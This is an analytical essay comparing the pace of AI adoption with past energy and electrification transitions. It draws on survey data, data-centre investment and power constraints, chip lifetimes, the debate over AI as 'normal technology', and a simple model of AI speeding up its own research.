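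Bick and colleagues point to cost as a likely reason for the difference. PCs were expensive, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. Equal rates of use would therefore not imply equal benefits, because people will try a free product even if it helps them only a little.

People could try AI for free because computers and the internet were already widespread. Early motorists similarly benefited from existing roads. Counting from ChatGPT's launch also leaves out most of AI's formative phase, so the comparison measures only how fast a finished product reaches people who already have the equipment.

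AI also gained most of its lead in the first two years. The share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose from 44.6% in the summer of 2024 to 61.8% in the spring of 2026, which implies a turnover time of 11 years if everyone eventually uses it. The internet's rise from 20% to 60% implies 12 years, so AI has spread at roughly the internet's pace since 2024, though from a higher level.

Use at work has spread even more slowly, rising from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period, which gives a turnover time of 15 years. But a logistic curve through those two points reaches 10% in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT existed. Adoption must have been much faster at the start, so the 15 years describe recent growth, not the whole transition. People who could see an obvious use for AI probably tried it at once, leaving those whose jobs suit it less well or whose employers restrict it.

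Surveys give widely different estimates of how many workers use AI. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees found that 50% used AI at work in February 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). That increase implies a turnover time of nine years. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that only one worker in four used generative AI on the job in October 2025, The Washington Times (2026) reported, when Bick and colleagues put the share at 41%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one recent survey found a decrease. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, since a person who asks a chatbot for help once a month could reasonably answer yes or no.

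### Any use and share of use

The American factory census measured horsepower, so a plant with 5 horsepower of electric motors and 95 of steam counted as 5% electric. AI surveys count a firm as a user however little AI it uses. Comparing AI's turnover time of nine years with the 31 years for factory motors would therefore exaggerate AI's speed. The closest match to the AI surveys is Damron's count of North Carolina cotton mills that used any electricity, which gives a turnover time of about 20 years. By that comparison, AI is spreading through firms about twice as fast as electricity spread through the mills.

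The best available equivalent of a horsepower share is the share of all work hours that people spend using AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, estimate it at between 2.0% and 8.1%. The range is wide because respondents choose from broad bands, such as "between 1 and 4 hours per day". By this measure, AI in 2025 was roughly where electric motors were in 1899, when they supplied 4.8% of factory horsepower. Motors reached half of factory horsepower two decades later.

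Hours of use measure AI adoption less well than horsepower measured the adoption of motors. An hour with AI might replace a day's work or only improve an email. An agent that works overnight uses none of its owner's time, so the measure will increasingly understate AI's contribution if agents become common. AI's share of hours also shouldn't be expected to approach 100%, as the motors' share of horsepower did, because much work involves tasks that today's AI can't do.

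Occupations differ more in how many workers use AI than in how much time those workers spend using it. In the 2025 surveys, the share of workers who used AI ranged from 19% in personal services to 63% in computing and mathematics. Users in nearly every group spent between a tenth and a sixth of their hours using it. Only 27% of office staff used AI, but those who did spent slightly more time on it than programmers who used it.

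Adoption also looks more limited when researchers ask about particular tasks. For the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI's help. They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70% among the people who do it, and fewer than 3% of tasks have a rate of at least 50%. Firms show the same pattern. Among those that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

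Existing users may come to use AI for more of their work, even if the number of users stops growing. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes an initial effort, which workers make for one clear benefit and which then helps them use AI for other things. If so, the share of work done with AI could keep rising for years after the number of users levels off, as motor capacity did when factories that already had electricity moved to unit drive.

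### Output and profits

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that across organisations of all sizes, only 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, the function where this was most common, and 3% in manufacturing.

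ITPro reports, however, that 37% of respondents saw some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as in 2025. This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks, because a firm whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 5% would be counted the same way in both years. The results also depend on how the 1,719 respondents understood "scaling" and on their guesses about what caused changes in profit. Still, if many more firms had begun to benefit during the year, the share should have risen.

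AI agents have gone furthest in software, so it is an early test of whether more activity leads to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes the study. Before a team can release a program, someone has to decide what it should do, review the code and test it with the rest of the system. When only one of these stages speeds up, work piles up at the next.

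The downloads may instead be missing because customers have only so much use for new software, and reorganising the programmers would not change that. A fairer measure of value would include improvements to programs people already use, which may not lead to new downloads.

### Productivity and jobs

Workers say AI saves them time. In the 2025 surveys, workers in occupations where people spent 10 percentage points more of their hours using AI reported saving 3.5 points more of their time, or about 20 minutes per hour of use. If that rate held for everyone, AI would save 0.7% to 2.8% of all work hours. These estimates rely on workers' guesses about how long the same work would have taken without AI, and employers gain only if workers use the saved time to produce something else.

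National data offer a less subjective test. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *Mind the Gap* that productivity has grown faster in recent years in industries that use AI more. The relationship is statistically significant and similar in size in the United States and Europe. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, because industries that were already improving may have adopted AI sooner. Industry averages don't allow the before-and-after comparison that Damron used for mills.

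Even if AI caused all of the difference in output per hour, it could have done so by speeding up writing and coding in firms that had not reorganised.

Effects on employment are harder to find. Bick and colleagues see no clear link between an industry's AI use and changes in its number of jobs. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 66% of firms using AI in the Census supplement said it mainly helped workers with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Of the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 84% had not changed their workforce, 6% had reduced it and 5% had added positions.

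These answers could miss some job losses. A firm that quietly stops hiring junior staff may not think it has cut jobs, and an industry's total can stay level while one group of workers does worse. But job losses would not be a reliable sign of reorganisation. American factories reorganised in the 1920s while output was growing, and firms in the St. Louis Fed's region now describe something similar on a small scale. The bank's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that AI is helping them produce more with their existing staff, and that most expect little change in staffing over the next year, although many expect to need different skills.

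### Signs of reorganisation

If AI led workplaces to reorganise as American factories did in the 1920s, finished output should rise nearly as much as activity. In software, releases and improvements would catch up with the growth in code, presumably because teams had changed how they plan, review and test.

Comparisons between firms would reveal more than national totals. If AI works as electricity seems to have done in North Carolina's cotton mills, firms that rebuild a whole process around it should pull ahead of firms that only give their staff a chatbot. New firms should also have an advantage, because they have no old process to replace. Few of the surveys record whether firms have rebuilt a process around AI. The Goldman Sachs survey comes close: only 18% of the owners who used AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

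A change in what firms buy would be another sign. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* reports that 32% of respondents in the McKinsey survey said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents. A firm that starts making something it used to buy has moved work from a supplier to its own staff, even if its number of AI users stays the same.

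## The chips, buildings and power that AI needs

A firm that starts using AI usually buys no equipment for it. Its staff type into a browser, and the work happens on chips in a distant data centre that another company has paid for. Copying AI software costs almost nothing, but running it takes machines, so AI still needs the kind of heavy investment that Smil blames for slow energy transitions. The historian Ahamed (2026), who has just written a book on the American railway boom of the 1870s, says that boom was the last time private investors put money into a new kind of infrastructure on this scale.

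### Spending compared with the railways

In January 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $640 billion on buildings and equipment that year. By October they had raised their plans to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas.

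The table compares this spending with earlier American investment booms. The period averages come from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), and the railway peak comes from a column by Justin Fox in Advisor Perspectives (2025). The figures for five companies (the four above and Oracle) come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The last row comes from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026).

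| Investment | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, average for 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Railways, peak in the early 1870s | nearly 6% |
| Electrification, average for 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, average for 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre, average for 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| Five technology companies, 2025 | 1.2% |
| Five technology companies, 2026 forecast | 2.4% |
| AI infrastructure inside the United States, early 2026 | 0.8% |

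The last two rows differ so much because they measure different things. The 2.4% is the companies' worldwide spending divided by American GDP, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, and it includes spending on Amazon's warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI. Juniewicz counts only investment inside the United States and, for computers, only growth above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which leaves out any AI equipment that replaced other purchases. AI's real share for 2026 is probably between the two, near or above the average for electrification but well below the railways' peak.

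Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 2.8% of GDP for 2025 to 2032, more than any of the earlier averages. He assumes that the United States adds 200 GW of data centres, which is four times what it has now and the upper end of what developers have announced. The IEA expects the whole world to add about 120 GW by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. If the United States added only 100 GW, Van Nieuwerburgh's average would fall to 1.4%.

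AI is therefore capital-intensive, but it has still grown quickly so far. The five companies' annual investment is on course to grow fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Amazon's management told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but would mean missing the opportunity.

Financing could still limit the pace of construction later. Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after paying for its equipment, was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the largest companies' data centres need between 2025 and 2028. If those investors change their minds, investment could fall, as it did for American railways in the depression that followed the financial crisis of 1893, when it dropped to 0.3% of GDP.

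### Buildings, then chips, then the grid

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus for AI training costs about $8.2 billion. The chips and other computing equipment cost $5.6 billion and the building $2.2 billion. The substations and other power infrastructure cost only $0.4 billion but often take the longest to complete.

A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. It often has to build a new one because older data centres are poorly suited to AI. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, and air can cool it. A rack of recent AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, which is too much for air cooling, so the building needs pipes for liquid cooling. Like the mill owners who bought electric motors, the owner of an older data centre may have to rebuild to get the full benefit of AI chips.

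Construction has nevertheless been very fast. The IEA used satellite images to track 93 data centres designed for AI, and Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026. That is a doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest site has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Solar output, by comparison, has been doubling about every three years.

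Chips are harder to get than buildings. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them running, and a shortage of it developed over about six months to spring 2026. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Even with eager customers, memory makers seem to need around two years to catch up with a jump in demand. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, is also in short supply, and the IEA expects both shortages to last for years, according to its *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

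Power takes the longest. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the delays for gas turbines, transformers (which change the voltage of electricity), grid connections and transmission lines on a scale marked at two, four and six years. TechRadar reports that a new wind or solar plant generally takes one to five years, while a transmission line can take three to five times as long. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that securing grid capacity and permits can take several years, and that in many places this matters more than finding land. A developer who starts the building and the grid application at the same time may therefore finish the building first and have to wait for power.

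Data centres planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more electricity than the local grids can currently supply at their peak. The IEA doubts that developers will build all of them. Even if they did, some of the capacity would probably go unused, because operators fill a data centre with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. The world's data centres have a capacity of about 120 GW, which would use some 1,050 TWh a year if it all ran constantly, but they used less than half of that in 2025. The horsepower of factory motors similarly overstated the power they used.

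Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating electricity on site from natural gas. About a fifth of the projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. A plant that serves one data centre has no grid to fall back on, so the owner must install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Turbines are also scarce because orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, which would help a good deal but would not replace the grid.

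These delays have slowed the companies less than one might expect. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion, only 3% of the total, because other firms were late in delivering capacity. However, spending is an imperfect measure of how much computing a company is adding, because it also rises when the company pays more for scarce memory.

### Electricity for the world and for one site

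Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. In its central projection from early 2026, the IEA expects total use to reach 950 TWh in 2030. Asianet Newsable reports that the later *World Energy Outlook* projects 1,000 TWh. Data centres' share of the world's electricity would rise from an IEA-estimated 1.5% in 2025 to around 3% in 2030.

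In both projections, growth slows slightly, to about 15% a year. In the early 2026 projection, consumption at sites that focus on AI triples by 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA cites equipment shortages as a reason it does not expect more. It thinks demand could exceed its central case after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded, so it treats the bottlenecks as delaying growth by some years rather than limiting it permanently.

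On a world scale the extra electricity is modest. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will rise by about 515 TWh over five years, which is less than the 636 TWh rise in solar output in 2025 alone. Data centres made up only about 8% of the growth in electricity demand that year. Coal became the main source of energy only once it supplied half of the world's fuel, but AI could become important to most businesses while using a few per cent of the world's electricity.

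World electricity totals don't show whether power is available at a particular site, and a solar farm in Pakistan can't supply a data centre in Virginia. One 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes and needs it day and night. Training can move to where there is power because nobody is waiting for an instant reply, and Van Nieuwerburgh finds that new construction is spreading to regions with spare electricity. The IEA also suggests that grid operators could connect a data centre sooner if its owner agreed to use less electricity when supplies are tight.

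### How long the chips last

About two-thirds of a company's spending on an AI campus goes on equipment that will be out of date within a few years. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres 7 to 40 years. Under the replacement formula, a steady stock of servers that last six years would have a turnover time of about five years, compared with 32 years for power stations that last 40.

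Others doubt that the chips will stay useful for six years. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year, and say companies will have replaced most of today's hardware within four years. Willison (2025) quotes the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who says that data centres need frequent new hardware to protect their profit margins, unlike the "century-long infrastructure" of the railways. Fox can hardly imagine that chips made in 2025 will be much use even a decade later.

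The dispute matters because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. A company that buys $100 billion of servers deducts about $17 billion from its profits each year if it expects them to last six years, and $25 billion if it expects four. A longer estimate therefore makes AI look more profitable in the early years, but if the servers don't last that long, the company has to record the loss later.

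Writing off a chip evenly over six years leaves nearly the same value after four years as cutting its remaining value by 25% a year, 33% of the original compared with 32%. The gap is wider after two years, at 67% compared with 56%. Neither estimate is a measurement of how long AI chips stay in service. Few chips are old enough to provide one, since about nine-tenths of the capacity at the sites the IEA tracks is less than two years old.

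A chip's useful life also depends on whether chips or electricity are scarce. As with an old power station, the owner compares the cost of running the old chip with the full cost of a new one. If new chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, the old chip can keep earning money for many years. If the site has no spare electricity, each old chip uses power with which a new one would do more work, so the owner has good reason to replace it while it still works. The memory shortage should therefore lengthen chips' lives, and the queues for grid connections should shorten them.

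Investors who overbuilt railways in the 1870s left behind track that was useful for generations, and some of it still is. If AI companies overbuild, the buildings and grid connections may remain useful, but most of the money will have gone on chips that lose their value quickly. The chips' short lives make it easier for a company to change course, but they also mean it must keep investing heavily just to maintain its capacity.

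### Improving the chips already installed

A company can improve an AI service without replacing any chips. A trained model is a large file of numbers, so the company can load a better one onto the servers that ran the old one. Every customer can then have the improvement at once, on old and new machines alike. Catalytic converters, by contrast, spread only as fast as old cars wore out.

Better software can also get more work out of the same chips. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Some of this gain comes from new chips and is limited to them, but software improvements can also help older chips. Meta expects to make Muse, its latest model, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It gave this forecast to investors who were worried about spending, so it deserves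 some scepticism.

An improved steam engine design could not do this for engines already at work. Each mill owner had to buy new parts, stop the mill and pay a mechanic to fit them.

Old chips can't run every new model well. A larger model may not fit in an older server's memory, or may run too slowly to be worth offering. A more capable model may also need more computing for each request, so the same chips serve fewer people. The upgrade is then available to everybody in principle, but the company has to ration it, charge more for it or buy more chips.

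### What a task costs

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper depend on what the analyst holds constant. The cost of a fixed task, such as answering a simple question in text, is falling steeply, but the tasks people ask for change. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a long task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. A customer's bill can therefore rise even if the cost of last year's task falls by nine-tenths.

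The price of an attempt can also mislead, because an employer wants finished work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half of the time, while a better one costs $3 and succeeds nine times in ten. Whenever a model fails, an employee spends $10 worth of time fixing the work. The average finished job then costs $6 with the first model and $4 with the second. Switching to the better model triples the price of an attempt but cuts the cost of a finished job by a third. If employees could fix each failure for $2 instead, the first model would be cheaper, at $2 a job against $3.20.

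Even an accurate study of prices per word, or of energy per query, can be of little use for predicting when AI will become cheap enough for a particular job. That depends heavily on how often the model fails and who pays for the failures, and both differ between occupations.

### Training models and serving users

AI companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run finished ones, but shortages of capital affect the two differently. Training resembles building a reactor, because the company has to assemble a very large amount of computing power before it knows how good the model will be, and it earns nothing from the model until training is finished. Delays in getting chips or power can directly hold back the next model, and few companies can afford to compete. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have public credit ratings, so they mostly rent capacity from larger companies that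 can borrow more cheaply.

Once a model exists, however, any number of people can use it without paying for the training again. A shortage of data centres in 2027 might delay a better model by a year, but firms would keep the models they already have. Workplace surveys report shallow use, which suggests that most firms are using only a small part of what present models can do. If so, slower training would take some time to affect how far they reorganise.

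The capital needed to serve users grows in proportion to use, and companies can add it in smaller steps, more as they would add solar panels. Simple requests need very little capital. The IEA calculates that if people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres consume now.

The constraint is much tighter for demanding work. If each of those queries took a thousand times as much energy, as some agent tasks may, the total would approach 4,000 TWh, about eight times what all data centres used in 2025. Nobody could quickly build enough capacity to supply that. But if the energy needed for a given task kept falling tenfold a year, three years of progress would cancel the thousandfold increase. The forecast therefore depends largely on whether that rate continues, and it is far too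 fast to assume for long. If each tenfold fall took two years instead, the same gain would take six years.

Capital constrains system-wide change more than it constrains a first trial. A company can give all its staff a chatbot with little effect on the world's supply of chips. If every company had agents working through the night, the companies would compete for the same memory chips, chip-packaging capacity and electricity, and prices would determine which of them could reorganise first.

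### Robots and laboratories

AI that has to move things also needs equipment outside the data centre. A better model can improve existing robots if they have the sensors and strength for the new task, but somebody still has to build and install each additional robot. In a laboratory, a model can suggest a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but the number researchers can run depends on their benches, instruments and materials, and on how long cultures take to grow.

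Machines that software already controls can gain some of the benefit of AI without being replaced. A grid operator can use AI to get more capacity from its existing lines, and the IEA thinks that better control of production could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries. But in the IEA's survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI, and the agency also finds that much equipment lacks the digital connections AI needs. If a pump has no sensor and is operated by hand, AI can at most advise the operator until the owner fits new controls or replaces the pump, and replacement may be decades away.

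## Whether energy is the right comparison for AI

Some uses of AI need new machines and others need only a browser, so we can't tell from equipment costs alone whether energy transitions are a good guide to AI. A forecaster also has to decide which past technologies AI most resembles, and that choice can change the forecast by half a century.

### The reference class problem

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a single event by putting it in a class of similar events and seeing how often the outcome occurs there. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the difficulty with this method in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), in a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces: "an individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes". Different classes give different probabilities. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons can be grouped with 50-year-olds,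 smokers or runners, and an insurer would find a different death rate in each group.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main accounts of probability have their own version of the reference class problem. Philosophers often treat it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency, but he argues that it also arises when a probability is defined as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid choosing a class by calling the forecast a personal judgement.

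Forecasts of how long something will take are ambiguous in the same way. AI shares at least one important feature with each technology in the table. The last two columns are based on the illustrative assumptions that AI will eventually do all work and that it did 5% of work in 2025. The 5% is the middle of the range of 2.0% to 8.1% of work hours that Bick and colleagues estimated from their 2025 surveys.

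| Past case | Feature it shares with AI | Turnover time (years) | Years from 5% to 50% | AI would reach 50% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, worldwide | Needs a vast physical supply system | 90 | 60 | 2085 |
| Electric motors in US factories | Users must reorganise to get the full benefit | 31 | 21 | 2046 |
| Locomotives replacing steam on US railways | Works with a network that already exists | 12 | 8 | 2033 |

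One response is to choose the narrowest class that still contains enough cases. For AI, narrowing the class quickly leaves too few. Technologies that changed how most firms work include steam, electricity, computers and perhaps a few others, but the class of software that can write software contains only AI.

Capability, adoption and system-wide change are better forecast separately, because each can have its own reference class. People who disagree about how fast AI will spread are sometimes forecasting different things.

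### The case for the comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. They think AI could matter as much as electricity did, but they expect its economic effects to take decades. They divide the process into four stages: inventing new methods, developing products, adoption by users, and a broader diffusion that can include changes to firms, social norms and laws. The last stage is close to what economists mean by system-wide change. They argue that something limits the speed of each stage.

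Researchers can slow invention by crowding around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But this limit matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

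Products take longer to develop than methods because developers often have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each version was safe before they could test the next one more widely. Many firms also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm. In medicine and economic policy, learning something new can require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

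Safety concerns in particular slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. The software company Epic made a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases.

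People can also be slow to use a product they already have. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). The model for the last stage is factory electrification as David described it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides based on the essay, Narayanan names it as the historical analogy and gives "Over decades" as the answer to how soon AI will transform the economy.

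None of these limits depends on the price of equipment. Copying software costs almost nothing and chips wear out within years, but neither fact shows that a hospital can safely change how it diagnoses patients. The objection that energy is capital-intensive, while software is not, therefore does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. It does weaken arguments that rely on Smil's point about investment. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that developers can deliver a new capability to everyone at once, but they think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

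But capital caused much of the delay in their main historical example. David gives three reasons why factories were slow to benefit from motors, and two of them, expensive electricity and old mills that still worked, concern capital. The 31 years that motors took to spread through American factories therefore include both delays that AI shares and delays that it mostly avoids. An insurance company, for example, can redesign how it handles claims without rebuilding its office. Nobody knows how long factories would have taken if power had been cheap and walls easy to move, so there is no good way to work out how many of the 31 years to subtract for AI.

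Some of the limits are also choices. *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic analysis of the essay, reduces it to one prediction, that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people will keep AI under close supervision even when it is tempting not to. Past transitions are some evidence for the prediction but very little evidence that people will make that choice, which depends on competition, law and public opinion in the next few decades.

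### An objection to the class itself

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that institutions absorb technology slowly but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI. On this view, electricity may be the wrong comparison because earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI imitates thinking itself. The reply argues that better comparisons for adoption are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years.

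The objection is reasonable when applied to whether AI is an ordinary kind of technology, because a slow start would not show that the eventual change was small. On the question of speed, however, it supports the other side. Institutional limits will apply to whatever institutions adopt, however new it is, unless the technology changes the institutions too. Even according to the reply, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

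Social media is also a poor guide to system-wide change. A person could join Facebook in a few minutes without anyone redesigning a workplace, so its growth is better evidence of how fast people try a free product.

### What "Moore's Curse" compares

Smil himself gives a reason to doubt that energy transitions are a good guide to AI. In *Moore's Curse*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, he argues that people expect too much of other technologies because they have seen how fast microchips improve. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip keeps doubling, which for a long time it did about every 18 months. Smil compares that pace with improvements in other technologies.

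| What changed | Period | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Components on a microchip | Long-run rate | 46% |
| US corn yields | Since 1950 | 2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% |
| Light per watt from indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |

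(The 46% is a continuously compounded rate. A number that doubles every 18 months grows by 59% from one year to the next.)

Smil puts most gains in energy, materials and transport at 1.5 to 3% a year, which doubles performance in 23 to 46 years. He doesn't discuss AI in the article, and his aim is to stop people using progress in chips to forecast progress in energy. If he is right that the two are so different, progress in energy technologies such as turbines shouldn't be used to forecast progress in chips or the software that runs on them.

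These figures all measure performance or cost rather than adoption, which can proceed at a very different speed. The chips in personal computers improved at roughly the rate of Moore's Law, yet the computers took between 12 and 20 years to reach 60% of Americans. Solow made his remark about the productivity statistics six years after the IBM PC appeared.

Performance affects diffusion indirectly. Mansfield found that firms adopt profitable innovations sooner, and a product that improves by 50% a year can become profitable for new users much faster than one that improves by 2%. "Moore's Curse" is therefore strong evidence against using energy to forecast AI's capabilities, but weaker evidence against using energy to forecast how long firms will take to adopt AI.

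### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the two focus on the most cautious adopters when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan today. AI also resembles a human assistant in some ways, so people can consult it at work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. *Lab vs. Life* argues more generally that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies required employers to adapt the job.

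The critics expect AI to be more like a diesel locomotive running on existing track than an electric motor installed in an old mill. If they are right, AI would not need many of the complementary changes that delayed electricity's benefits, or it could help make them.

Several surveys support the view that people are starting to use AI quickly. The AI Futures Project cites one in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. That implies a turnover time of about a year and a half, shorter than in any of the energy cases, although differences in who answered may explain part of such a sudden jump. The two sides cite very different numbers for doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis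 in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap.

Even the higher numbers are for people using AI within their existing jobs. The AI Futures Project points out that doctors could start so quickly because they mostly bypassed their institutions. This also means the institutions have not changed. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot still sees the same patients in the same appointments.

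Bold adopters can force others to follow if they win enough business, but this can take a long time. Massachusetts cotton mills were still operating in 1929, although they used far less purchased electricity than their younger rivals in North Carolina.

There is less evidence that AI removes the later obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while the real delays come from regulation and other outside constraints. In law, both sides of a case can use AI to produce more arguments, so neither saves much time. OpenAI has also sent engineers to help customers, such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, use its models. If the models could already do most of this work, OpenAI would have less reason to send people.

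AI could still make this work much cheaper. In 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and offered free installation. A program that reads a firm's records, writes the connecting software and trains the staff would provide some of the same help. To find out whether AI has this effect, researchers would have to measure how long firms take to redesign a process around each new generation of AI. If that time fell steadily in similar firms, AI would probably be making its own adoption easier, although firms learning from one another could also reduce the time.

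### Whether AI can speed its own research

AI could also speed up change by improving itself. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three inventions that affected productivity in different ways. Light bulbs raised productivity as they spread, but the growth stopped once everyone had them. The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to further inventions and new kinds of factory. The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, although they too expect firms to take a long time to integrate it.

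Energy technologies also contributed to their own growth, as steam engines did by draining coal mines. But designing better engines took human engineers, who were limited in number.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI contributes to AI research. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers reach the same capability with less computing. By one measure, training a model to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 took 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019. Efficiency therefore improved about 2.5 times a year.

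In the model, better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They may make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it can help more with research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress speeds up without any growth in researchers or computing if

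a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the pace of new improvements, b is the effect of efficiency on AI's capability, and c is the effect of capability on the pace of improvements. The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate falls unless a doubling of efficiency at least doubles the yearly improvement.

For illustration, suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress slows unless someone adds researchers or computing. If AI becomes twice as useful in research and c rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. A change in how much AI helps can therefore determine whether progress slows or accelerates.

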